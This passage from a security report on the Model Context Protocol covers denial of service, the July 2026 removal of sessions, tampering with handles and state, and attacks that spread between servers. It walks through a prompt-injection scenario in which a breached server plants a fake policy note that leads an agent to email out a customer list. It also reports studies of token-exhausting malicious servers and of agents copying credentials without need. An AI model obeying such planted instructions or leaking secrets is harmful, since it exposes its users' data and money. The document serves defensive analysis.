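Under the July 2026 specification, the client still starts a local server as a program. Python code published in September accepted any command and had neither a list of permitted commands nor a "dangerous mode". The settings in Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, the documentation for a test version of the TypeScript SDK, also lacked both safeguards.

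By default, the Python and TypeScript kits pass a local server only a few of the host's environment variables, so it doesn't automatically receive keys stored in the others. The MCP project recommends turning on a similar restriction in the C# kit for untrusted servers. Even with these restrictions, a malicious program can still read keys from the user's files.

The maintainers have also clarified in writing what they consider their responsibility. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run code because the user has started it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to limit a server's permissions has to enforce those limits separately. This is reasonable when the user chose to run the server, but it doesn't settle what should happen when an application lets a stranger choose which server to run.

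The Model Context Protocol's best-practice guidance calls stdio "not inherently vulnerable". It requires hosts that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the full command, warn that it may be dangerous and get the user's approval. It recommends a sandbox but doesn't require one. These rules can protect a user from a misleading installation link, but on a public web application the attacker may be the user who sees the warning and approves the command.

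More rules may follow. The protocol's Security Interest Group has taken up how clients can verify the programs they start and how to isolate local servers, according to Model Context Protocol. The group reviews proposals and passes them to other teams, so it can't change the software development kits by itself.

The July revision gave developers more to do in other areas. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that it moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a similar assessment from the internet company Akamai. OX Security, by contrast, had asked for more of the protection to be built into shared code.

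When OX Security published its findings, its table of affected products marked LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched, six products as "reported", and Upsonic as "warning". Langflow has since turned off automatic login by default, which probably removes the easiest way for someone without an account to reach its server settings.

Users also need to know that a fix exists. In October 2026, researchers at Pillar Security warned that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had fixed a critical remote code execution flaw without announcing it. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this left people running vulnerable versions unaware of the risk.

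## Denial of service and the July 2026 removal of sessions

An attacker who can't run programs on an MCP server may still be able to stop other people from using it, which is called denial of service. One badly formed request may crash the server, or a flood of requests may use up its memory and processing time. A malicious server can also deny service to an agent by keeping it calling tools until its owner's budget runs out.

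In July 2026, MCP's maintainers removed sessions, the records that servers kept about each connected client, mainly to make busy servers more reliable and easier to expand. The change also removed some ways of overloading or hijacking a server, but it requires developers to write new checks.

### Requests that crash a server

When a program hits an error it can't continue past, it raises an exception. Well-written code catches the exception, sends the caller an error message and moves on to the next request. If nothing catches it, the whole server may stop working.

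MCP's official Python SDK had a denial-of-service flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53366* (2025), a malformed request could cause an unhandled exception, after which the server returned only errors until somebody restarted it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53366* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7 and lists version 1.9.4 as the fix. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-53366*, the repaired code catches the exception and returns an invalid-input error to the caller, so only the bad request fails.

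A second flaw in the same SDK became public the same day. OSV's *CVE-2025-53365* (2025) describes how a client could open a session and then deliberately trigger an exception that crashed the server. Version 1.10.0 fixed this, so a developer who had updated only to 1.9.4 was still vulnerable.

OSV also scores the second flaw 8.7. This score reflects only the loss of service, because the flaw didn't expose or change any data. How long an outage lasts depends on the operator. Many hosting platforms restart a crashed program automatically, but the attacker can then send the same request again. SentinelOne therefore recommends an alert for servers that restart unusually often.

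### Floods of valid requests

An attacker can make a server unavailable by sending it more requests than it can handle, even if the server has no bugs. If the customer-records server in the sales example can handle 100 searches a second and an attacker sends 10,000, the salesperson's request waits in a queue until the client times out. MCP tools can make this easier for the attacker, because a short request may start a long database query or run a program.

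The security vendor Securin describes a server that runs JavaScript for AI assistants. The server limited how much time and memory each script could use, but not how many scripts a caller could run. An attacker could keep submitting demanding scripts, each within its limits, until the server stopped responding to anyone else.

Operators can limit how many calls each user makes, how large the inputs and replies are, and how long a call may run. These limits work better per account than per IP address, because a hosted AI application may send many users' calls from the same address. They also help when an agent accidentally floods the server, for example by repeating a failed call.

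Checking inputs can itself take a lot of computation. The July revision allows more complex input formats for tools, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate advises developers to limit how deeply these formats can nest and how long a check can take.

### Tool results that run up an agent's bill

In the attacks above, the server is the victim. A malicious or hijacked server can instead make the agent do unnecessary work, which the agent's owner pays for. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. (These tokens have nothing to do with access tokens.)

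Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Max Tokens* on six models: Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, a DeepSeek version of Llama, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who surveyed server logins. They took tasks from two tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL, and turned each tool into an MCP server. After dropping tasks in which the model never called the tool, they had 464 tasks on 185 servers.

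The researchers then made a malicious copy of each server. They changed only the text the model could read, such as input descriptions and progress messages, and the timing of the real result. The copy first returned messages that the job was still in progress and needed another call with a long input. It returned the correct result only after several such calls. A search program tried many wordings and kept those that produced long chains of calls while leaving the final answer correct.

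The average number of tokens that the models wrote for each task rose enormously:

| Model and task collection | Normal server | Malicious server | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 times |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times |

The headline multiple of 658 is so high partly because Mistral Large wrote very little on normal servers. Seed-32B wrote the most under attack, but its multiple was much smaller because it wrote more on normal servers. The number of tokens indicates the cost of an attack better than the multiple does.

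Earlier attacks of this kind made a model write one very long response, so the limit on a single response also limited the damage. In this experiment, the limit was 16,384 tokens, but it applied to each call separately, so six calls could produce about 98,000.

The user may not notice anything wrong, because the answer is often correct. Across the models and task collections, 76% to 96% of attacks produced both the long chain of calls and a correct answer. With normal servers, the models completed 84% to 100% of tasks.

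The attack also harms other users of the same hardware. It roughly halved the speed of an unrelated job because the long conversations took up so much of the machines' memory. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

The experiment used a simulated agent, prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. None of the six models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and a newer model might detect the attack sooner. The attacker also has to control a server that the agent already uses. The attack can work well under these conditions, but the experiment didn't measure how often it would succeed against a current commercial agent.

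### From one question to a hundred-dollar bill

Suppose the salesperson asks for a customer's phone number. The model reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, writes a 100-token call, rereads the conversation with the call added, and writes a 200-token answer. This example ignores the server's short reply.

Suppose a malicious server gets the model to make six calls, each adding 10,000 tokens to the conversation, before the server supplies the phone number. The host sends the whole conversation back to the model after every call, so the model reads 2,000 tokens the first time, 12,000 the second, and 62,000 before it writes the final answer.

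Assume that the provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written:

| | Normal request | Request through the malicious server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | 1 | 6 |
| Tokens written | 300 | 60,200 |
| Tokens read | 4,100 | 224,000 |
| Cost | $0.011 | $1.05 |

The malicious server makes the question about 94 times more expensive. A hundred such questions would cost $105 instead of about $1. With a spending limit of $100 a day, the agent could normally answer nearly 9,000 questions, but under attack it would stop after 95.

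The cost of reading grows faster than the number of calls. If the server required 12 calls instead of six, the model would write about twice as much but read 3.6 times as much. Some providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which would reduce the cost of reading.

A cap on tokens or tool calls is the simplest defence, but it only limits the loss. In tests by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, the attack usually adapted to the cap and used up most of the allowance. Safety models that reviewed the conversation flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because these models look for harmful content, which a long list of tool inputs doesn't contain.

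The researchers recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern. This should work well for simple tools, since a phone number lookup should not need 10,000 tokens of input. The comparison would be harder for a tool that edits long documents, because its inputs and number of calls vary widely.

### Little evidence on how many servers are vulnerable

Securin scanned 2,518 MCP repositories in 2025 and classed 1,492 of them, or 59%, as vulnerable to denial of service. This is weak evidence about servers in use, because Securin doesn't explain its criteria for vulnerability, and a flaw in a repository may be in code that the running server never uses.

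Some of the flaws Securin lists are in software packages that the servers include. One, in a package called brace-expansion, appears in 1,101 servers, although Securin describes it as difficult to exploit. Securin gives this as 26.33% of servers, but 1,101 of 2,518 is about 44%. The mistake doesn't directly affect the 59% figure, but it's a reason to be cautious about Securin's other figures.

Padilla wrote three tests for denial of service but didn't run them on live servers for ethical reasons. That was the right decision, because a successful test could have cut off a stranger's service. As a result, the largest set of active tests on live servers can't confirm or contradict Securin's figure, and nobody can yet give a reliable percentage. Researchers could run such tests on their own copies of public servers, as Ananto and colleagues did for other flaws.

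Even a good estimate of how many servers are vulnerable wouldn't show how often attackers try to overload them or how many agents have run up large bills because of a malicious tool.

### How sessions worked before July 2026

Before July 2026, a client opened a connection to a remote server as follows:

1. The client sent an opening request with its name, the version of MCP it used and the features it supported.
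2. The server replied with the same information about itself. It could also issue a session ID, a string that identified this connection.
3. The client confirmed that it was ready and included the ID in every later request.
4. The server used the ID to look up what it had stored about the client.

*The New MCP Specification*, an analysis for Akamai by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, calls session IDs high-value targets because an attacker who obtains one can impersonate a logged-in user. Suppose the customer-records server checks the salesperson's access token only when the session opens and relies on the session ID after that. An attacker who finds the ID in a log can add it to a request, and the server will treat the attacker as the salesperson. If the server numbers its sessions in order, the attacker can guess a valid ID.

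The old protocol made this attack possible, but only against servers that relied on the session ID alone. A careful developer could prevent it by checking the access token, which the client already had to send with every request, and confirming each time that the session belonged to the same user. Long random IDs also made guessing impractical.

Sessions also used memory. A server had to keep each session's record until the client closed the session or the server decided that the client had gone. An attacker could use up memory by opening sessions and abandoning them. If each took 50 kilobytes, a million abandoned sessions would take up 50 gigabytes. Short time limits and a maximum number of sessions per user would reduce the problem.

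Sessions also caused difficulties under legitimate traffic. A busy service runs several copies of its server behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. The load balancer had to send each client back to the copy that held its session, or all the copies needed access to a shared session store. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* adds that operators had to preserve or move active sessions when they changed the number of copies or updated the software. If one copy failed, its clients might have to start again.

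Some operators had avoided these problems by running servers without sessions. Supabase did so, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, but this made it hard to ask the user for confirmation during a tool call.

### What each request carries now

The July revision removed both the opening exchange and the session ID. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, notes that a tool call used to take two web requests, one to open the session and one to call the tool. Now it takes one, which carries everything the server needs:

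| Information | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| MCP version | The server can reject a version it doesn't support |
| Features the client supports | The server knows what kinds of reply the client can handle |
| Client's name and version (recommended) | The operator can see which application sent the request |
| Operation and tool name, repeated in the web headers | Load balancers and security filters can handle the request without reading its body |
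| Tool inputs | The server can carry out the call |
| Access token, if the server requires one | The server can check who is calling |

This design is called stateless because the protocol no longer requires the server to remember anything between requests. Any copy of the server can answer any request. Because there are no protocol sessions, attackers can't steal their IDs or fill the server's memory with abandoned ones.

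The revision also allows a server to prompt the user for information only while it is handling a request from the client, so a compromised server can't present a fake question at any other time. Earlier versions recommended this limit but didn't require it.

However, many tools still need to keep data between requests. A shopping tool has to track which basket the user is filling, and a payment tool may need to wait for approval. Developers now have to build this capability into the tool, and doing it badly can bring back the old risks.

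### Handles and state that a client can change

The maintainers recommend handles for work that spans several calls. For example, one tool creates a basket and returns its ID as the handle, and the model includes that ID whenever it adds an item. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session data because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools.

Handles also create a risk because they are part of the text that the model reads and writes, whereas session IDs normally travelled outside the model's context. Kale warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to read a handle or plant a different one, and describes such a handle as a valid credential.

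This is true only if the server accepts the handle without checking who owns it. Suppose the salesperson's agent is writing a contract, and an email tricks it into using the handle of an attacker's document. The server should compare the handle's owner with the user in the access token and refuse the write if they differ. The same check would stop an attacker who copied the salesperson's handle. Backslash Security, another security vendor, recommends checking the handle and the token together.

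The check won't catch a planted handle that belongs to another of the salesperson's own contracts, because the salesperson is allowed to edit both contracts.

Tools that pause to ask a question create a similar problem. Suppose a tool needs approval to delete three files:

1. The server returns a question for the user, along with a block of data called `requestState` that records where the task stopped.
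2. The client gets the user's answer.
3. The client repeats the original call, adding the answer and the same block of data.
4. Any copy of the server can use the block to finish the job.

The client holds the data between steps 1 and 3 and could change it. In the maintainers' example, anyone can decode the random-looking block to find the step number and the names of the three files. If the server checked in step 1 that the user was allowed to delete those files and doesn't check again, a malicious client could substitute other names. Backslash Security gives the example of someone changing the amount or recipient of a payment.

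The server can prevent this by signing the block with a secret key and rejecting it if the signature doesn't match. The signed data should include the user, the original request and an expiry time, so that nobody can use the block for another purpose. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification calls for developers to verify the block but doesn't provide a standard method. Teams will therefore write their own, and some will probably make mistakes.

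A signature also doesn't stop a client from sending the same approved payment twice. The server has to record which approvals it has already used, so it still needs to store some state.

Duplicates can happen without an attacker. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, Model Context Protocol requires the client to send the call again with a new request ID. If the email server had already sent the message, it could now send it twice. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) lists retries and duplicate calls among problems other parts of the system now have to handle. A developer can give each email its own number and ignore any repeat.

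### Headers that disagree with the message

The new headers let a security filter identify which tool a client is calling without reading the request body. This is faster, but a malicious client can put one tool's name in the header and another's in the body. If the filter reads only the header, it may allow what looks like a harmless search while the server carries out a deletion.

The specification requires servers to reject requests in which the two disagree, so the attack should fail against a server that follows the new rules. The danger is greater if the filter reads the new headers but an older server behind it ignores them. Operators should make sure both have been updated before relying on the headers for security.

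Developers can also copy tool inputs into headers. Zavodchik and colleagues warn against doing this with passwords, API keys or personal data, because every load balancer and logging system along the way may be able to read them.

Requests have a `_meta` field for extra information about the client. An attacker can write anything there, including a claim to be an administrator or to belong to another company. The server should rely on the access token instead.

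Developers need to take similar care with a new label that indicates whether caches may share a reply between users. If a developer marks private data as public, a shared cache could cause the kind of leak between customers that Adversa AI suspected at Asana.

Zavodchik and colleagues also identify a risk in MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers display interactive pages inside an AI application. An attacker might use a tool to store malicious code that would run when another user opens the page. The host has to isolate the page from the rest of the application, but the attacker could still show a fake login form or copy whatever the page displays.

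### Long-running tasks as a new way to overload servers

When a job takes too long for the client to wait, the Tasks extension allows the server to reply with a handle and continue working in the background. The client can use the handle to check progress or cancel the job.

This lets attackers keep a server busy with little effort. Zavodchik and colleagues describe an attacker who sends one request for a resource-intensive job and immediately disconnects. The server continues to use memory, processing time or database storage, although nobody may ever collect the result. The attacker can then start another job.

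This weakness isn't entirely new, since background jobs are common in other web services and MCP had an experimental version of tasks before July. The server decides which calls can become tasks, and its developer can require a login, limit how many jobs each user runs, and stop any job that takes too long or that its client has stopped checking.

The revision removed the command for listing tasks because, without sessions, the protocol had no safe way to determine which tasks to show a client. This protects other users' tasks, but it may prevent a legitimate client that loses a task's handle from finding and cancelling that task. A server-side time limit on tasks is therefore important even without an attacker.

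Removing sessions transferred a good deal of work to developers. Zavodchik told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers build their servers, but "entirely" is too strong, since the specification still requires some checks, such as rejecting mismatched headers. Akamai published its analysis before the final release, so it describes possible attacks rather than observed ones. The company also sells products to protect MCP servers.

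### Adoption by late 2026

The official TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the revision on the day of its release, and Anthropic began adding it to Claude products. *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that infrastructure companies and other vendors announced support or released working versions within days. Quarkus, a Java framework, had added support by September.

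Servers were much slower to change. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) cites a study by Sunkavalli, who randomly sampled 400 servers from the official MCP registry about four weeks after the release. Sunkavalli could test 188 of them, and only three (1.6%) used the new version. Allowing for sampling error, the true share among testable servers was probably below 5%.

If many of the other 212 servers were commercial services that required a login, they might have updated sooner than hobby projects that anyone could test. A registry sample also counts a server with millions of users the same as one with none, so the share of tool calls using the new version may have been higher than the share of servers.

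Adoption had probably increased by December, as more developers updated their SDKs, but the August result suggests that it started from a very low level. The maintainers designed new clients to work with older servers, so operators have less reason to upgrade quickly. A server that supports both versions has to protect both the session IDs used by older clients and the handles used by newer ones.

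## How a breach of one server spreads through an agent's work, and what limits it

An attacker who takes over one MCP server may be able to reach other tools, accounts and agents in the same workflow. Security researchers call this spread a cascade. It can happen even if every other server has no flaws, because the attacker may find a valid key to the next system or get the user's agent to make the next call.

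### Four routes from one server to the rest

- False results: the model reads what the breached server returns and may act on it when it calls other servers.
- Stored tokens: the attacker copies credentials kept on the server and uses them on other services.
- Network position: the attacker connects from the server to internal systems that outsiders can't reach.
- Shared memory and messages: the agent saves or passes on something it got from the server, and other agents read it.

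A false result from the document server can influence a call to the email server because the host puts every reply into the same context. Hosts do little to prevent this. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that they don't verify which tool the model selects or what inputs it writes. In one of the paper's examples, two connected servers both offer a tool for sending email, and the host doesn't check that the model picked the one the user meant.

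An attacker who breaches a server can use its stored tokens and network position without involving the model. The Mittwald attacker, for example, read session tokens through the company's MCP server.

Shen and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit a server's position in the network to request the cloud machine's own credentials, as in SSRF, or scan the company's internal addresses for a vulnerable database. If the server runs in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, the attacker may also be able to list the other programs there and their secrets. They also cite an analysis by the software company Docker in which 33% of MCP tools allowed unrestricted network access. Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* warns that an exposed server can, in the worst case, give an attacker control of a company's whole cloud account.

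The harm can also spread through other agents. Gaire and colleagues point out that one agent can offer its abilities to another as an MCP server. If an attacker steers a database agent, for example, a coding agent that relies on it will receive false results.

### From a breached document server to a stolen customer list

Suppose a malicious update gives an attacker control of the document server in the sales example. The server runs in a sandbox, where it can open only the contracts folder and has no network access. The salesperson asks the agent to send one customer a renewal offer:

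1. The model looks up the customer through the customer-records server.
2. It asks the document server for current prices. The breached server returns the real price list with an added note, written to look like company policy, that an outside firm must review all renewals.
3. The model follows the note and asks the customer-records server for every contract due for renewal.
4. It sends the list to the outside address through the email server.
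5. It sends the customer the offer and tells the salesperson that the job is done.

Each call looked valid to the program that handled it:

| Program | What it saw | Why nothing looked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document server (breached) | A request for the price list | The agent needed the prices for the offer |
| Customer-records server | Two searches with the salesperson's token | The salesperson is allowed to view all of these accounts |
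| Email server | Messages to a customer and an outside firm | The salesperson is allowed to write to anyone |
| Host | Every call and reply | Each call named a real tool and had inputs in the right format |

The sandbox worked, in that the document server never contacted the internet or the other servers. The agent, acting as a confused deputy, moved the data using the salesperson's permissions.

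Only the host had enough information to detect that the salesperson had asked about one customer and the agent had fetched all of them. If the host had asked for approval, the search in step 3 would probably have looked routine. The unfamiliar address in step 4 offered the best chance to stop the attack.

### What Pynt's 92% figure counts

This attack requires both a way to get hostile text to the model and a tool that can do harm. Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security software, examined 281 popular MCP set-ups and found that 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, 72% had a sensitive capability such as file access, and 9% had both. Pynt classed that 9% as high risk.

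Pynt also reported that the risk rises to 92% with ten servers. If each server independently has a 9% chance of being high risk, the chance that at least one of ten is high risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.09)^10 ≈ 61%

Part of the difference comes from combining servers. A web-reading server may be unable to change anything, and a file server may never read outside text, but an agent connected to both can read outside text and change files.

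Pynt's percentages are enough to calculate how often this would happen with randomly chosen servers. Of single servers, 87% don't take untrusted input, 28% have no sensitive capability, and 24% have neither trait. The chance that a group of *n* servers includes both traits is therefore:

1 − 0.87^n − 0.28^n + 0.24^n

The last term adds back groups with neither trait, which the formula would otherwise subtract twice.

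| Servers | Pynt's figure | At least one server has both traits | Both traits appear somewhere in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

Combinations therefore raise the figure for ten servers to 75%, still well below 92%. If the servers are independent, no other way of pairing the traits could raise it to 92%, because there is a 25% chance that none of the ten takes untrusted input.

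Real set-ups aren't random, and developers may often combine web readers with tools that run code. Pynt's announcement says that 52% of three-server systems "were found to be" at high risk. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Pynt's figures as estimates and notes that Pynt didn't disclose its formula, although the wording of the announcement suggests a count of real systems.

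The figures for three or more servers closely fit a simple formula with a 22% risk per server, which gives 53%, 71% and 92%. The 22% equals the sum of Pynt's 13% and 9%, but adding them would be a mistake because the 13% already includes the 9%. The match could be a coincidence, and the formula gives 39% for two servers rather than Pynt's 36%.

Pynt's figure counts dangerous configurations, however it was calculated. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* calls these "high-risk compositions". VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* wrongly presents the figure as the probability of exploitation, which also requires an attacker to deliver the text, the model to follow it, and the host to allow the calls. VentureBeat also describes the risk as growing exponentially, although each added server raises it by less than the one before.

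The number of servers is a poor guide to risk. Ten servers that never read outside text don't create this combination, whereas the GitHub server in Invariant Labs' demonstration was dangerous on its own.

### How often attacks spread between servers

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested how often a breach of one server affects the others. They used servers for files, Git, a database and Slack messaging, plus one built to attack. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all well behind those available in late 2026. The whole study included 847 attack scenarios, many adapted from existing prompt injection tests.

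For the test on spread, they connected up to five servers and gave the attacker control of one:

| | 1 server | 2 servers | 3 servers | 5 servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack succeeded | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attack spread to another server's work | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

An attack counts as "spread" if it disrupted or misused what another server was doing, even if the attacker didn't break into that server. The paper doesn't report how many scenarios the researchers ran for each number of servers, or whether the spread figures are shares of all attacks or only of successful ones. Dhamsania attributes the 78.3% figure to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, but the figure matches Maloyan and Namiot's result.

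Maloyan and Namiot also compared MCP with direct function calls, using the same tools and attack text. Attacks across servers succeeded 61.3% of the time through MCP and 19.7% without it. The researchers attribute the difference to MCP's lack of isolation between servers, but this explanation is incomplete because direct function calls normally put every result into one context too. Some other difference in the set-up may have affected the models, so the comparison is weak evidence that MCP itself tripled the success rate.

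Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, tested an attack much like the sales example. In their test, a legitimate tool fetched the hostile text from outside material, and no server was breached. They built ten chains of popular tools, each with one tool to read outside text, one to read private data and one to send data out, and tried the attack ten times on each chain. It succeeded in 36 of the 100 attempts, and at least once on nine of the ten chains.

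The most successful chain, which used a web reader, a file server and Gmail, worked in eight of ten attempts. The attack worked with five of the seven models and all five host applications that the researchers tried. An attacker who controls a server might succeed more often, since they can tailor the hostile text to each request.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 12,230 tools and confirmed that 1,062 (8.7%) could perform at least one of the three steps. These tools were spread across 370 of 1,360 servers. Only two servers could perform all three steps alone, so most such attacks would need several servers. Such figures depend heavily on definitions. Pynt, for example, found a sensitive capability in 72% of set-ups.

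### How secrets spread without an attacker

An agent may move secrets between systems even when nobody is trying to steal them. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight trustworthy servers and ordinary work tasks. They planted fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then checked whether the agents wrote any of them elsewhere.

Some tasks required this, such as copying a whole project. The researchers therefore looked separately at tasks such as writing a report, where the agent could have left the credentials out:

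| Model | Runs in which the agent spread a credential unnecessarily |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% |

The type of task mattered more than the model. When GPT-5.4 saved information from a web page that included credentials, it copied the credentials unnecessarily in 66.7% of runs. An agent can often select only the parts it needs from files and databases, but it receives a web page as a block of text that it has to filter.

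Some of these copies stayed on the same server, for example in a different folder, so the rates include more than spread between servers. They also count only exact copies, which leaves out secrets that the agent rephrased or encoded. Still, they suggest that an attacker who controls one server could collect credentials from others just by waiting.

### Spread from one agent to another

Many agents save notes in files for later sessions. If an attacker gets an instruction into those notes, it can outlast the conversation that introduced it. The agent may also pass it to other agents that have no connection to the breached server.

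*Mind Viruses* (2026) tested how an idea spreads between agents, using pairs that exchanged messages. The researchers cleared each agent's conversation between sessions but kept its files. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained both the idea and directions likely to make the agent pass it on. In one example, the infection rate at the third step in the chain was about 16%.

The idea tends to spread to a growing number of agents when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infection at each meeting. If *p* is 16%, that is more than about six agents. This rough rule assumes that most of the agents they meet aren't already infected and that nobody intervenes.

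Scanning saved notes may not help much. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents summarised toxic messages, and other agents wrote replies based on the summaries. A standard toxicity filter rated at least 99% of the saved summaries clean, although some of the replies were clearly toxic. The study covered hostile language rather than instructions to misuse tools, but a filter for hidden instructions could have a similar weakness.

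Blocking messages between agents wouldn't close this route either. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies an attack that spreads between assistants only through files that people share as they work. The assistants belong to different people and have separate memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers turned off the agents' memory feature, and some agents passed on harmful goals through shared files instead.

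The survey also describes a simulation of up to one million agents in which an attack spread through random paired chats. All of these results come from experiments, which show that an attack can spread between agents but not how fast it would spread among real companies' agents, which have different tools, permissions and contacts.

### No confirmed case of a full cascade

No incident made public by early December 2026 appears to show the complete sequence, in which an attacker breaches an MCP server, uses its replies to steer a victim's agent, and causes harm through a second server.

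The Mittwald attack, which compromised 56 customer projects, came closest in its effects to a breach that spreads through an agent's work, but Martin and Cornelißen report no case in which the attacker steered a customer's agent. The Chainstack attacker moved from an open MCP server to a live database, also without any reported help from a model.

In a test by Invariant Labs, an agent had access to both a malicious server and a trusted one for the messaging service WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then later switched to one that led the agent to hand over the user's messages. Yosef describes another test, in which text from a web page passed through one server and reached a tool that runs commands.

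Victims might not notice such an attack, and attackers may have had little need for it so far, because someone who has already copied a server's stored tokens can use them directly without having to persuade a model.

### How this differs from an ordinary intrusion

Long before AI agents existed, intruders used stolen passwords and internal connections to move from one system to another. Security teams call this lateral movement, and a cascade is arguably the same problem under a new name.

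The objection is largely right about stored tokens and network position. The attacker exploits these directly, and the standard precautions apply, such as limiting what each credential can do and separating internal networks.

An attack through false results is different because the agent itself reaches the other server, using valid permissions. On an ordinary network, an intruder on the document server would still need a password, a flaw or an open connection to reach the customer records. In the sales example, the intruder needs none of these because the agent can already use both servers. Putting the two servers on separate networks doesn't help, since the host connects to both. Gaire and colleagues add that a conventional firewall can't judge the intent behind an MCP message.

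The closest older parallel is phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into sending a file. Like the agent, the employee uses valid permissions, but an employee may find the request odd and ask a colleague, while an agent can complete the whole sequence in seconds with nobody watching.

This route also has disadvantages for the attacker. It works only if the model follows the instructions, which did not happen in 64 of Zhao and colleagues' 100 attempts. The attacker can do only what the connected tools allow. Every call also passes through the host, so defenders can check all calls in one place.

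### Narrow tokens and separate agents

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns of "unverified task propagation", in which a task passes between servers or agents without anyone checking its origin, scope or purpose. The guidance advises treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a security review.

Tokens with narrow permissions limit the damage if this check fails. If the agent's token for customer records covers only the customer in the current task, the server will refuse the search for all renewals even if the model follows the false note. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with minimal permissions even for its internal MCP traffic.

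Narrow tokens are difficult to set up because a person or program has to decide what each task requires before it starts. If the model makes that decision after reading hostile text, the protection is much weaker. A narrow token may also leave gaps, since one that allows the agent to send a single email could still let it address that email to the wrong recipient. None of the experiments described here measured how much narrow tokens reduce the spread of a breach.

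Another approach is to give untrusted material to a separate agent. The NSA recommends dividing tools and models into trust zones according to the data they handle. In the sales example, one agent could read the price list without access to customer records or email. It would return only a price and a date to a second agent, which would write the offer without seeing the note about an outside review.

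This separation works best when the first agent can return only fixed types of value, such as numbers. If it returns a written summary, the summary may still contain the hostile instruction. Many useful tasks need more than a few numbers, so complete separation limits what the agents can do.

### Measured effects of isolation and approval

Maloyan and Namiot measured that cost by changing how freely data could move between servers. Li and colleagues tested instructions to the model and a program that removes credentials before the agent writes them elsewhere:

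| Measure | Result without it | Result with it | Effect on ordinary work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the model to get confirmation before passing data between servers | 61.3% of attacks succeeded | 47.2% | Not reported |
| Ask the user before data moves between servers | 61.3% of attacks succeeded | 31.7% | Completed tasks fell from 94.2% to 87.4% |
| Block all movement between servers | 61.3% of attacks succeeded | 8.7% | Completed tasks fell from 94.2% to 61.8% |
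| Give GPT-5.4 detailed rules and examples for leaving out secrets | 13.9% of runs spread a credential unnecessarily | 0.3% | Little change |
| Remove known credentials automatically (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, web tasks) | 79.5% of runs spread a credential | 51.3% | No clear change |

Blocking all movement prevented most attacks, but it also prevented about a third of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Such blocking is reasonable for a server that handles public web pages and doesn't need to work with the others. It would make the sales agent almost useless, because writing an offer requires customer details, prices and email.

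Asking the user had smaller drawbacks, but the result depends on users reading each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may start clicking "Allow" out of habit. A host can make this less likely by asking only about risky calls, such as those that send data to a new address or fetch far more records than the task needs. It should also show where the data came from, since the recipient's name alone may look harmless.

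Detailed instructions worked very well for GPT-5.4, but less well for the other two models. In one test environment, credentials still spread in 12% of runs across all risky tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 26.9% with MiniMax-M2.7. A short general reminder about privacy helped little with any of the three. The tests also did not include an attacker, who could add contradictory instructions.

The automatic guard doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it has to recognise the secret. Li and colleagues tested it on 39 pairs of runs with one model, so its true effect could be considerably larger or smaller than they measured.

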